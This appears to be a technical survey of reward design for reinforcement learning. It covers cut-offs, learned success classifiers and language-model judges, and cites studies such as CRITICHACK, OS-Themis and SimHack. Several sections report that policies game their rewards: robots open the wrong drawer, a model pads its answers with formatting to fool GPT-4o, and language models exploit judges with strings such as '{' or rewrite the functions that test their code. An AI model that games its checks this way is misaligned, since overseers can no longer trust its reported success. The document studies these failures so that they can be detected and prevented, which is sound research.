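A graded reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep improving. In another experiment, a language model rewrote slow programs. It earned 0 if the new program gave wrong outputs, and otherwise a reward equal to the new program's speed relative to the original, with no cap at 1. At the start, 2.1% of its attempts were both correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, which reliably earns 1, and its average reward settled just below that. With TailRL, its average reward reached 2.92.

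### Did the test become harder too?

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to gather information by asking questions over several turns. In one task, preference estimation, the model has to work out hidden preferences. PPO's result on this task reportedly fell from 55.33 to 4.33 when the cut-off rose from 0.85 to 0.95.

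The two figures alone don't show whether the test stayed the same, so what looks like reward becoming too sparse to learn from could be the effect of a harder test. If the result is the share of attempts that pass the training cut-off, raising the cut-off made the test harder as well as the reward sparser. An agent with scores spread evenly between 0.76 and 0.96 would pass a cut-off of 0.85 in 55% of attempts and one of 0.95 in 5%, so the pass rate could drop this much without any change in the policy.

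Scoring both trained models at 0.85 would separate the two explanations. If the model trained at 0.95 still passed about 55% of the time, it would have learned just as much, and the drop would come entirely from the stricter test. A much lower pass rate would mean the stricter reward had damaged learning. Without that comparison, the drop is weak evidence about what the agent learned.

A stricter cut-off could do real damage because it turns more attempts into failures. Zou and colleagues argue that failed attempts can reduce the credit given to good early questions. When a model loses track of the problem, it asks uninformative questions for the rest of the attempt, and its estimated chance of success falls. The advantage calculation passes part of that fall back to earlier steps, including the useful ones. They found that the advantages of early tokens in failed attempts drifted negative,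 and drifted less when they ended training attempts once the model appeared to be stuck.

### Counting many objects

In some tasks a fixed cut-off seems to work as well as a finer reward. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, used GRPO to train a small model that finds every instance of a named object in a picture, sometimes hundreds of them. A program pairs the predicted boxes with the true ones and accepts a pair if its IoU is above 0.5. The reward is

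$$-(FN + 0.3\,FP)$$

where $FN$ is the number of objects missed and $FP$ the number of unmatched boxes, including duplicates. A matched box with an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as a perfect one.

They also tried F1 and panoptic quality, which weights each matched pair by its IoU. Neither gave a consistent improvement. Panoptic quality is the more direct test of whether the cut-off did any harm, because F1 doesn't depend on how tightly a matched box fits.

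The main difference from the single-object task is that the total reward is still graded. With one object and one cut-off, only two rewards are possible. In a picture of 200 objects, an attempt that finds 150 with 10 false boxes receives −53, and one that finds 160, also with 10 false boxes, receives −43, so GRPO can easily distinguish them.

The model also had different weaknesses. It already placed boxes reasonably well after supervised training, but in crowded pictures it missed objects or reported the same one repeatedly, and the simple reward penalizes exactly those mistakes. During reinforcement learning it tried out different positions for a box but always used its preferred size, so a reward for tighter boxes had fewer alternatives to compare. (Letting it vary the sizes as well brought no further gain.)

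The cut-off may still have hurt performance at strict IoU levels. In the single-object experiment, the three rewards gave indistinguishable results at an IoU of 0.5 but very different results at 0.9. Comparing Falcon's rewards at 0.9 would show whether the same happens here.

### Copying only the attempts above a cut-off

Designers also use cut-offs to choose which attempts an agent should imitate. In success conditioning, they collect attempts, keep the successful ones and train the policy to copy them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes what this achieves. For a single decision, if the old policy chose action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$, the new one chooses it with probability

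$$\pi_+(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid a)}{\Pr(\text{success})}$$

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. But the policy hardly changes if all actions succeed at similar rates. With two equally likely actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one update raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

When scores are graded, the designer first has to decide what counts as a success. One option is to label an attempt that scores 0.7 as a success with probability 0.7, so that the success rate equals the average score. Russo calls this reduction faithful, because improving the success rate then improves the true objective. The more common choice, known as return thresholding, is to count every attempt above a cut-off as a success. Russo proves that the two choices are related by

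$$\frac{\text{gain with a cut-off}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{cut-off}}}{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{faithful}}} \times \rho$$

Each gain is measured in the true average score, and CV is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their mean. $\rho$ is the correlation between the actions' pass rates and their true average scores. A cut-off speeds up improvement if it spreads the success rates further apart while still favoring the right actions.

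Russo's example has 100 actions, and the policy starts by choosing among them at random. One action reliably scores close to 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 but mostly scoring near 0 or 1. The table uses a simplified version in which each volatile action's score follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution and the reliable action's score follows Beta(18, 2).

| What counts as success | Reliable action succeeds | A volatile action succeeds | New probability of the reliable action | New average score |
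|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update yet | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Score above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Score above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the average score rises 2.6 times as much as with faithful labels, because most volatile attempts now fail. A cut-off of 0.99 makes the policy worse than it was before the update. The volatile actions exceed 0.99 by luck about four times as often as the reliable action does, so the policy learns to favor them. This happens even though the scores are accurate and every attempt the policy copies scored above 0.99.

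This problem arises only if the outcome varies after the agent chooses. A box's IoU is fixed once the network draws it, so the cut-offs in the object-location experiment couldn't favor a lucky box over a good one.

Russo's calculations assume unlimited data. In practice, the strict cut-off would also discard about 94% of the attempts, leaving fewer to learn from. The example is artificial and doesn't show where to put the cut-off in a real task. It does give a good reason to track the average score as well as the pass rate, since a rising pass rate could mean that the agent is taking bigger risks.

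### Several thresholds in a row

With several thresholds, an agent that has passed one still has a reason to aim for the next, whether by improving or by gaming the test. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models an agent that climbs a series of levels, like a student taking a series of exams. In each round, a classifier promotes the agent, demotes it, or leaves it where it is if the evidence is unclear. Higher levels bring larger rewards. Gaming takes less effort than improving, but it raises the score without raising the agent's ability.

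An agent that looks only at the current round always chooses gaming. Over many rounds, though, improvement can leave it with more reward because part of each improvement lasts. In the paper's main simulations, the agent keeps 90% of its ability from one round to the next. Each unit of effort spent on improvement subtracts 0.80 from its reward, and each unit spent on gaming subtracts 0.75. Suppose it needs a score of 3 to hold its level. An agent with a real ability of 3 loses 0.3 between rounds, and restoring it subtracts 0.24 from its reward. An agent with no ability has to fake the whole score every round, which subtracts 2.25.

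The agent still has to build up that ability. If the next threshold is far away, reaching it may take more effort than the promotion is worth, so a short-sighted agent won't try. Closely spaced thresholds make each step worth the effort. Huang and colleagues prove that, with suitable spacing, a short-sighted agent that never games spends most of its time near the top level, while one that never improves stays around the highest level at which gaming from scratch is still worthwhile. With small enough steps, the agent that never games can also earn more in the long run, though this may not hold if gaming takes much less effort than improving or the rewards are very large.

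These proofs compare agents that can only improve or only game. Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could do either or both in each round and that took later rewards into account. When there were many levels with small gaps, it put more effort into improvement than into gaming, even though each unit of improvement reduced its reward more. But the closer spacing made the classifier less certain about neighboring levels and its decisions generally less accurate. The trained agent, the highest scorer of ten training runs, only approximates the best possible one.

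A little improvement can make gaming more effective. In a simulation with ten levels, agents chose at random between improving and gaming in each round. When they improved in fewer than about 10% of rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply, because the occasional gain in ability let them reach more levels and game the classifier there. When they improved in more than about 40% of rounds, they ended up mostly at the top level.

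The model fits students better than it fits a policy in training. Its main result depends on improvement carrying over from one round to the next while gaming does not. A policy that has learned an exploit retains it in its parameters, as it would a real skill, and can repeat it with little or no extra effort. Closely spaced thresholds would still make rewards less sparse for such a policy, but they might reinforce the exploit as readily as the skill.

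## How do agents exploit a classifier that decides the reward?

The cut-offs in the last section applied to accurate scores, but many tasks have none. For these, designers train a classifier to decide from camera images, screenshots or text whether an attempt succeeded. The agent then also earns rewards for any failure that the classifier labels a success.

How many of the rewards are undeserved depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $\rho$ the share of successes that the classifier accepts (its recall) and $\alpha$ the share of failures that it accepts (its false-positive rate). The share of rewards that go to real successes, which is the classifier's precision, is

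$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,\rho}{p\,\rho + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

| Success rate | Rewarded successes per 1,000 attempts | Rewarded failures per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. But at a 1% success rate, there are so many failures that most rewards go to failures, even though the classifier mistakenly rewards only a small share of them.

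An agent can still learn from a classifier with low precision if the errors are random. Each success has a 95% chance of a reward and each failure only 5%, so the average update favors success. But real classifiers accept some kinds of failure much more often than others, and training makes the agent produce those kinds more often.

### Training raises the false-positive rate

Two hypothetical classifiers both accept 95% of successes and 5% of failures before the agent trains. The first accepts failures at random. The second accepts 95% of the failures that look like successes, which make up about 5% of all failures, and rejects the rest. The agent starts with a 1% success rate and trains by copying accepted attempts, as in Russo's analysis. Each outcome's new share of attempts is therefore proportional to its old share times its acceptance rate.

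| Rounds of training | Random errors: success rate | Random errors: false-positive rate | Systematic errors: success rate | Systematic errors: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| 3 | 99% | 5% | 16% | 95% |

When the classifier's errors are systematic, the first round removes every failure except the lookalikes. The false-positive rate rises to 95%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Successes and lookalikes now earn the same reward, so the agent stops improving. Both classifiers would have had the same error rates if tested on the agent's early attempts.

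The example leaves out exploration. A real agent can also find failures that the classifier accepts but that never occurred before training.

### Robots that reached unfamiliar states

Robotics researchers encountered this problem years ago. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method of the time. A user supplies images of successful and failed outcomes, a classifier learns to tell them apart, and the robot's reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability of success. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so it also gives the robot some guidance before it succeeds.

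However, policies learned to reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, where the classifier wrongly predicted success. With a fixed set of examples, the user could prevent this only by supplying failures from the entire range of possible states.

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps training the classifier while the robot learns. The user's images of success are the positive examples, and the states that the policy visits are the negative ones. If the policy finds a state that the classifier mistakes for success, that state soon becomes a negative example and its score falls.

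VICE labels every visited state as negative, including real successes, so the two classes have to stay balanced in each training batch. Suppose a share $q$ of the visited states are real successes that look like the user's images, and each batch contains $k$ visited states for every user image. When the classifier sees a picture of success, the label is positive with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+kq}$$

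In a balanced batch, $k$ is 1, so this probability never falls below one half, even when the policy always succeeds. A state that the classifier wrongly accepts matches none of the user's images, so its score falls towards zero. With 200 visited states per user image, a policy that always succeeds would lower the score of real successes to 0.5%, barely above that of an exploit. A classifier trained on such batches could also be right more than 99% of the time by always predicting "no", like the fraud detector in the first section.

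VICE usually needed around 50,000 example images and millions of steps of experience. Singh and colleagues reduced both by querying a person during training. At fixed intervals, the person judges whether the state with the highest predicted success since the last query really is a success. Querying the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. Only high-scoring states can be false positives worth exploiting, and training pushes the policy toward them. With 25 to 75 queries per run, real robots learned to push mugs onto a coaster, put books on a shelf and drape cloth over an object in one to four hours.

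### Which mistake does more harm?

A classifier can reward failures (false positives) or reject successes (false negatives). Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the two errors on a robot arm that had to reach a target position. In one version, they changed negative rewards to positive with a set probability, and in the other they changed positive rewards to negative. The agent still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives increased.

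Their explanation is that a false positive encourages the agent to return to a state that doesn't solve the task. After a false negative, the agent can still learn from other successes that earn a reward. But the errors in this experiment were random, so the agent had no particular failure to exploit. The results show how false positives disrupt learning but may understate the harm from systematic errors.

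Lin and colleagues then eliminated false positives by rewarding only an exact match with the goal image. A robot would almost never produce an exact match, so they used hindsight relabeling, which gave about 45% of the training examples a positive reward.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, make a similar case for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen. They consider a policy with one good and one bad outcome, and show that the average update is proportional to

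$$p(1-p)(\rho - \alpha)$$

Accepting fewer failures therefore strengthens the average update if the false-positive rate falls by more percentage points than recall does. Precision can improve even when this condition fails, because precision depends on the proportional changes in the two rates. For example, if recall falls from 90% to 80% and the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, precision rises but the average update weakens.

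*OS-Themis* assigns four roles to language models that also take images. A selector picks the key steps of an attempt, a verifier compares the screenshots before and after each one, a reviewer checks for missed failures, and a judge decides whether the attempt earns the reward. The table shows how three versions scored 1,409 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

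| Version | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 14.6% | 73.8 points |
| All four roles | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 76.0 points |
| Without the judge | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 4.4 points |

Adding the reviewer meets both conditions, since recall falls by 6.1 points and the false-positive rate by 8.3. The precision figures would be much lower for an agent that rarely succeeds. At a 10% success rate, precision would be 59% for the full system and 40% without the reviewer.

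The last row shows the limit of this argument. Without the judge, an attempt counts as a success only if every key step passes, and the system rejects 95% of real successes. *OS-Themis* trains agents with groups of four attempts. At a 10% success rate, about 45% of groups would contain an accepted attempt under the full system, but only 4% would without the judge, so the reward would become sparse again. The table's figures come from scoring recorded attempts, and Li and colleagues did not train an agent without the judge.

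How much recall is worth giving up depends on the success rate. As a rough estimate, if errors are random and each attempt pushes a large policy equally hard in its own direction, the number of attempts needed for a reliable update is proportional to the variance of the reward divided by $(\rho-\alpha)^2$. The table compares this number with the number needed under a perfect classifier.

| Success rate | Accepts 10% of failures | Rejects 90% of successes |
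|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 10% | 2 times as many | 11 times as many |
| 50% | 1.2 times as many | 19 times as many |

When the agent succeeds 1% of the time, a classifier that accepts a tenth of the failures is slightly worse than one that rejects nine tenths of the successes. When the agent succeeds half the time, accepting a tenth of the failures does hardly any harm. So if the classifier's errors are random, precision deserves priority mainly while the agent rarely succeeds. If they are systematic, false positives are dangerous at any success rate.

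Training with *OS-Themis* raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 47.6% to 54.7%. Training with ZeroGUI, a simpler judging method that used the same underlying model, raised it to 51.7%. But *OS-Themis* had higher precision and higher recall than ZeroGUI on the recorded attempts, so this comparison can't show that precision matters more than recall. A better test would be to train one agent with the reviewer and one without it.

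### Rewards for moving the wrong object

Newer robot reward models can judge tasks they weren't trained on, from a video and a written instruction. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. The model, Robometer, estimates the robot's progress and the probability of success after each frame. To teach it to follow the written instruction, they included pairs of videos of different tasks and trained it to give no credit for the video that didn't match.

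An experiment on a real robot arm compared Robometer with an earlier model, RoboReward. The arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The reward at each step was the model's progress estimate minus 1. An episode ended as a success once Robometer's predicted probability exceeded 0.6, or once RoboReward gave its top score of 5.

| Reward model | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Success rate after training |
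|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot moved an object other than the bowl, and only 12% of its acceptances were correct. The policy still improved from its initial 20%, which is possible as long as the reward favors success on average. On a two-stage task, RoboReward often accepted corn dropped near the pot instead of in it, and the policy didn't improve.

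Robometer had no wrong acceptances, which is encouraging, but it made only 18 acceptances, all on one task. A model that is wrong in one acceptance out of ten would still get 18 right in a row 15% of the time.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a task where Robometer makes the mistake it had avoided with the bowl. In their simulation, a robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimeters. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further and fails to open the middle one, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator records how the drawers actually moved, but the reward models receive only images.

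After learning from examples, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with different rewards, for 5,040 attempts per run. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's predicted probability of success at the last frame. A separate set of runs followed the published Robometer method, with a cost per step, a reward for progress and the rule that ends the episode above 0.6. Control runs used the simulator's own record of task completion. The table gives the average changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes.

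| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, final probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with the 0.6 stopping rule | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With each learned reward, success and wrong-object failures rose together. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The control runs started from the same policy and used the same training method, so the difference must come from the reward. All five main Robometer runs increased both outcomes, and in three further runs per reward, Robometer again produced more wrong-object failures.

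The stopping rule didn't help because it accepted the wrong drawer more readily than the right one. On attempts from a related experiment, predicted success exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes.

The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm. In 120 trials for each kind of reward, wrong-object failures occurred 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion, compared with 8.3% before either kind of training. The difference between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

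### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training, Robometer seemed to separate successes from failures well. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success gets the higher score 85% of the time. Against a wrong-object failure, it does so only 54% of the time, which is little better than a coin flip. The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the rest about 91% of the time:

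$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result changes the probability of each attempt $\tau$ from $\pi_0(\tau)$ to

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its reward. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average of all attempts. On the drawer task, the averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures, with an overall average of 0.32. Training therefore replaced the other failures with both successes and wrong-object failures.

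On a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to a wrong stack was a correct one. In one arrangement, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements where they predicted no increase, wrong stacks disappeared.

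Robometer's scores on the drawer task hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers asked for the upper drawer instead, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. The bowl experiment could not have revealed this mistake, because a bowl looks different from the objects around it, while the drawers differ mainly in position.

The successful remedy changed the images given to Robometer. After each attempt, the software copies the simulation, puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and renders the images again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show no progress. Training on these images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. The method needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset individual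 objects. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

The researchers designed both tasks in these experiments to include a tempting wrong object, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. They are strong evidence that the problem can occur even when the success rate is rising.

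### A language-model judge that favored formatting

Language models that grade written answers can have similar weaknesses. The blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a training run in which GPT-4o compared Qwen3-4B's answers to general-knowledge questions with reference answers. Qwen3-4B earned a reward for each answer GPT-4o marked correct. After about 400 steps of GRPO, the share of answers marked correct on SimpleQA, a test that wasn't part of the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

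Su then checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training to see whether they contained the reference answer.

| Model | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The post doesn't explain why GPT-4o marked only 31.3% of this sample correct when the training curve had reached 95%. Even so, GPT-4o's false positives rose from about 1 of the 138 answers that lacked the reference text to about 40 of 140 after training. Searching for the reference text can miss correct answers that are worded differently, but that can hardly account for such a large increase.

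The trained model wrote longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". To test whether this style was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and the share marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Formatting seems to explain part of the effect, unless GPT-4o also changed the content. Grading the trained model's answers five times gave nearly the same result, so random variation in the grading wasn't the cause.

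This is one researcher's report of one run among 16. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and saw no more hacking in many further runs. The shorter prompt may have helped, but if the old one caused hacking in one run out of 16, all 16 new runs would avoid it by chance 36% of the time. Repeating the failed run with both prompts would be a fairer test.

### What can a different threshold repair?

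If a classifier gives a score, the designer can raise the threshold for accepting an attempt. This works well when failures usually score lower than successes. Suppose the scores of successes and ordinary failures follow bell curves of the same width, and the initial threshold accepts 95% of the successes and 5% of the failures. The last column adds failures that resemble successes as closely as the wrong-object failures did, so a success outscores one of them only 54% of the time.

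| Successes accepted | Ordinary failures accepted | Lookalike failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 5% | Less than 0.0001% | 4% |

Raising the threshold from the first row's value to the second's cuts the number of rewarded successes by almost half. But if all failures are ordinary and the success rate is 1%, precision rises from 16% to 91%. As the agent improves, the designer can lower the threshold again to reward the successes that the higher one missed.

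As with the ransomware detector, a threshold that suits an even mix can be too low when positives are rare. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to predict success, they gave finished and unfinished frames equal total weight because finished frames were much rarer. If its predictions are accurate for an even mix, a score of 0.6 means a true probability of about 14% when one frame in ten shows a finished task. A higher threshold can correct for this.

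No threshold can separate successes from lookalikes, because both pass at nearly the same rate. Raising the threshold mainly makes the reward sparser, and sometimes it increases the share of lookalikes among the rewarded attempts. Luo and colleagues also tested a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Across the attempts in that study, a success outscored a wrong-object failure only 37% of the time. If the scores follow bell curves as assumed above, a threshold that accepted 5% of those successes would accept about 12% of the wrong-object failures.

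The designer has to change the scores of lookalikes to remove them. On the drawer task, re-rendering the images lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes stayed above 0.6. With that gap, a threshold could reject most wrong-object failures and still accept most successes.

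## Are exploits more likely when honest success is rare?

An exploit may make up a larger share of each update on a hard task, where few answers are correct, than on an easy one, where correct answers earn most of the reward. GRPO also gives an accepted answer more weight when few others in its group pass. If exploits are reinforced more strongly for these reasons, making honest success more common should reduce hacking even if the verifier stays the same.

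### Two kinds of accepted answer

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* models the competition between correct answers and exploits. Its verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a hack. The average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the hacked share is $q = p_H/p$.

To work out when $q$ grows, the paper uses gradient flow, which leaves out sampling noise. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the average directions in which the parameters have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer, $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, then change at the rate

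$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Bigl[(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The second term in the brackets is the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same.

The first term is the leakage from correct answers to hacks. It is positive if the direction that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. For example, both correct programs and hacks have to compile. Learning to write code that compiles might help short hacks more than long solutions, which can still fail for other reasons. Leakage can also be negative, and if it then outweighs the hack bias, the hacked share falls.

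In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of three answers: one correct, one hack and one rejected. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are hacks. The table follows two such policies until the verifier accepts 99% of their answers.

| | Correct at the start | Hacks at the start | Correct at the end | Hacks at the end |
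|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 1% | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Easier question | 20% | 2% | 98% | 0.6% |

The exploit starts out equally common in both rows, but it takes over only on the hard question. The outcome here depends on the starting ratio of exploits to correct answers. If the exploit started at 0.1% on the hard question, the correct answer would take over there too.

In real policies, different answers share parameters, so updates to one answer can leak into others and change this result. In the paper's simulations of small decision problems, both reward and correctness rose when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers. When hacks started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, the hacked share grew even though hacks were a minority, and correctness rose before falling.

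Correctness can rise for a while even as the hacked share grows. If the verifier accepts 20% of answers and a tenth of those are hacks, 18% of all answers are correct. At 60% acceptance with 30% hacked, 42% are correct, but at 90% acceptance with 70% hacked, only 27% are. Correctness falls once

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

so that the shift towards hacks costs more correct answers than rising acceptance adds.

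The paper also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. This was the experiment in which correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before GRPO, hacks made up 39% of all answers and more than half of the accepted ones, so the outcome agrees with the simple rule. But the researchers planted the hint and fine-tuned the model on hacks beforehand. The experiment shows that hacks can displace correct answers, but it doesn't test the effect of difficulty, because correct answers weren't rare at the start.

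### The same judges on hard and easy problems

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, varied problem difficulty directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on math problems, and the only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept text with no mathematics in it, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model was right in 16.6% of attempts on the hard problems and 76.1% on the easy ones.

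The model almost never produced these strings on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with exploits of 14 kinds. During GRPO, they tested it every 10 steps on 200 answers. They counted an exploit as established when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests, and they took the first of those tests as the onset.

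Four judges and three random seeds gave 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their set of problems. In seven pairs, an exploit became established only on the hard set. In the other five, neither run was exploited, but three of those pairs used a judge that almost never accepts these strings. The p-value is 0.016, or 0.031 after correction for the paper's five main tests.

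Part of the reason is that an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on the hard set and nearly two thirds on the easy set, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Switching from honest attempts to exploits also raised the acceptance rate less on the easy set. One judge accepted "{" 63% of the time, which is three times the acceptance rate of a typical answer on hard problems but no higher than the rate on easy ones.

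This second reason limits what the test can show about easy tasks. An exploit that always works would still beat an honest success rate of 76%, so easy tasks may protect only against unreliable exploits. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources. The difference in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked at problems from a single source, but they didn't train on single-source sets. They cite similar evidence from CATCH, a coding testbed with planted loopholes, where a model's initial tendency to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affected when hacking emerged.

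### Which loophole comes first?

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. If the policy produces a string with probability $\hat{p}$ and the judge accepts it with probability $\text{FPR}$, its exposure is

$$256\,\hat{p}\cdot\text{FPR}$$

which is the expected number of rewarded exploits in a training step of 256 answers. They measured both factors before GRPO began. The table shows how often each measure named the first string that the policy went on to exploit.

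| Measure before training | 12 main runs with an exploit | 6 runs with two planted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 | 4 |

In the six runs in the last column, Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of exploit, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs in which exposure disagreed with one of the other measures and recorded their predictions in advance, so these runs are strong evidence that both factors matter.

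In the main runs, exploits became established after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. The six later runs reached onset at 62% to 73% of the step the formula predicted.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, one was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted the exploit strings more often, so it was exploited in all three seeds on the hard set, while the other was exploited in only one.

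Exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit takes hold. Once most answers in a group use that exploit, only an answer the judge accepts even more often can become more common. In several runs, a second string replaced the first for this reason. Repairing one loophole may also help little. When the researchers blocked the winning string in two runs and restarted them, another exploit became established only 10 and 20 steps later than the original.

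### Forecasting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied programming problems and defined onset differently, as the first training step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. They collected 325 GRPO runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, the model could write its own version of the function that tests its code. In the other, it could see a few example tests and hard-code their answers.

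The SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else for each training problem. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, calculates which ones GRPO would reinforce, and updates the probabilities for every problem. It learns from real runs how strongly a reward on one problem affects the others.

Deng and colleagues fitted it on 10 runs of the small model, then used it to forecast the larger model's results in eight new training setups, each of which they ran 10 times. For comparison, they also used five of each setup's runs to predict the other five.

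| Forecast based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The first row mainly shows how much onset varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. Even a forecast in the middle of all 10 runs would miss the median of five of them by roughly 12%, so SimHack's error is about as low as it could be in this test. That is surprisingly good for a simulator fitted on a smaller model, and the test is worth repeating on loopholes SimHack wasn't built around.

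The order of the problems had a large effect on onset. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orderings, which in real training reached onset 96.6% later on average than four standard ones. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with hacks.

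This fits the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. If rare success were all that mattered, the easy problems at the start should delay hacking. The explanation works only if hacking takes off once the hard problems arrive. One could check this by comparing when hacking takes off with how hard the problems are at that step.

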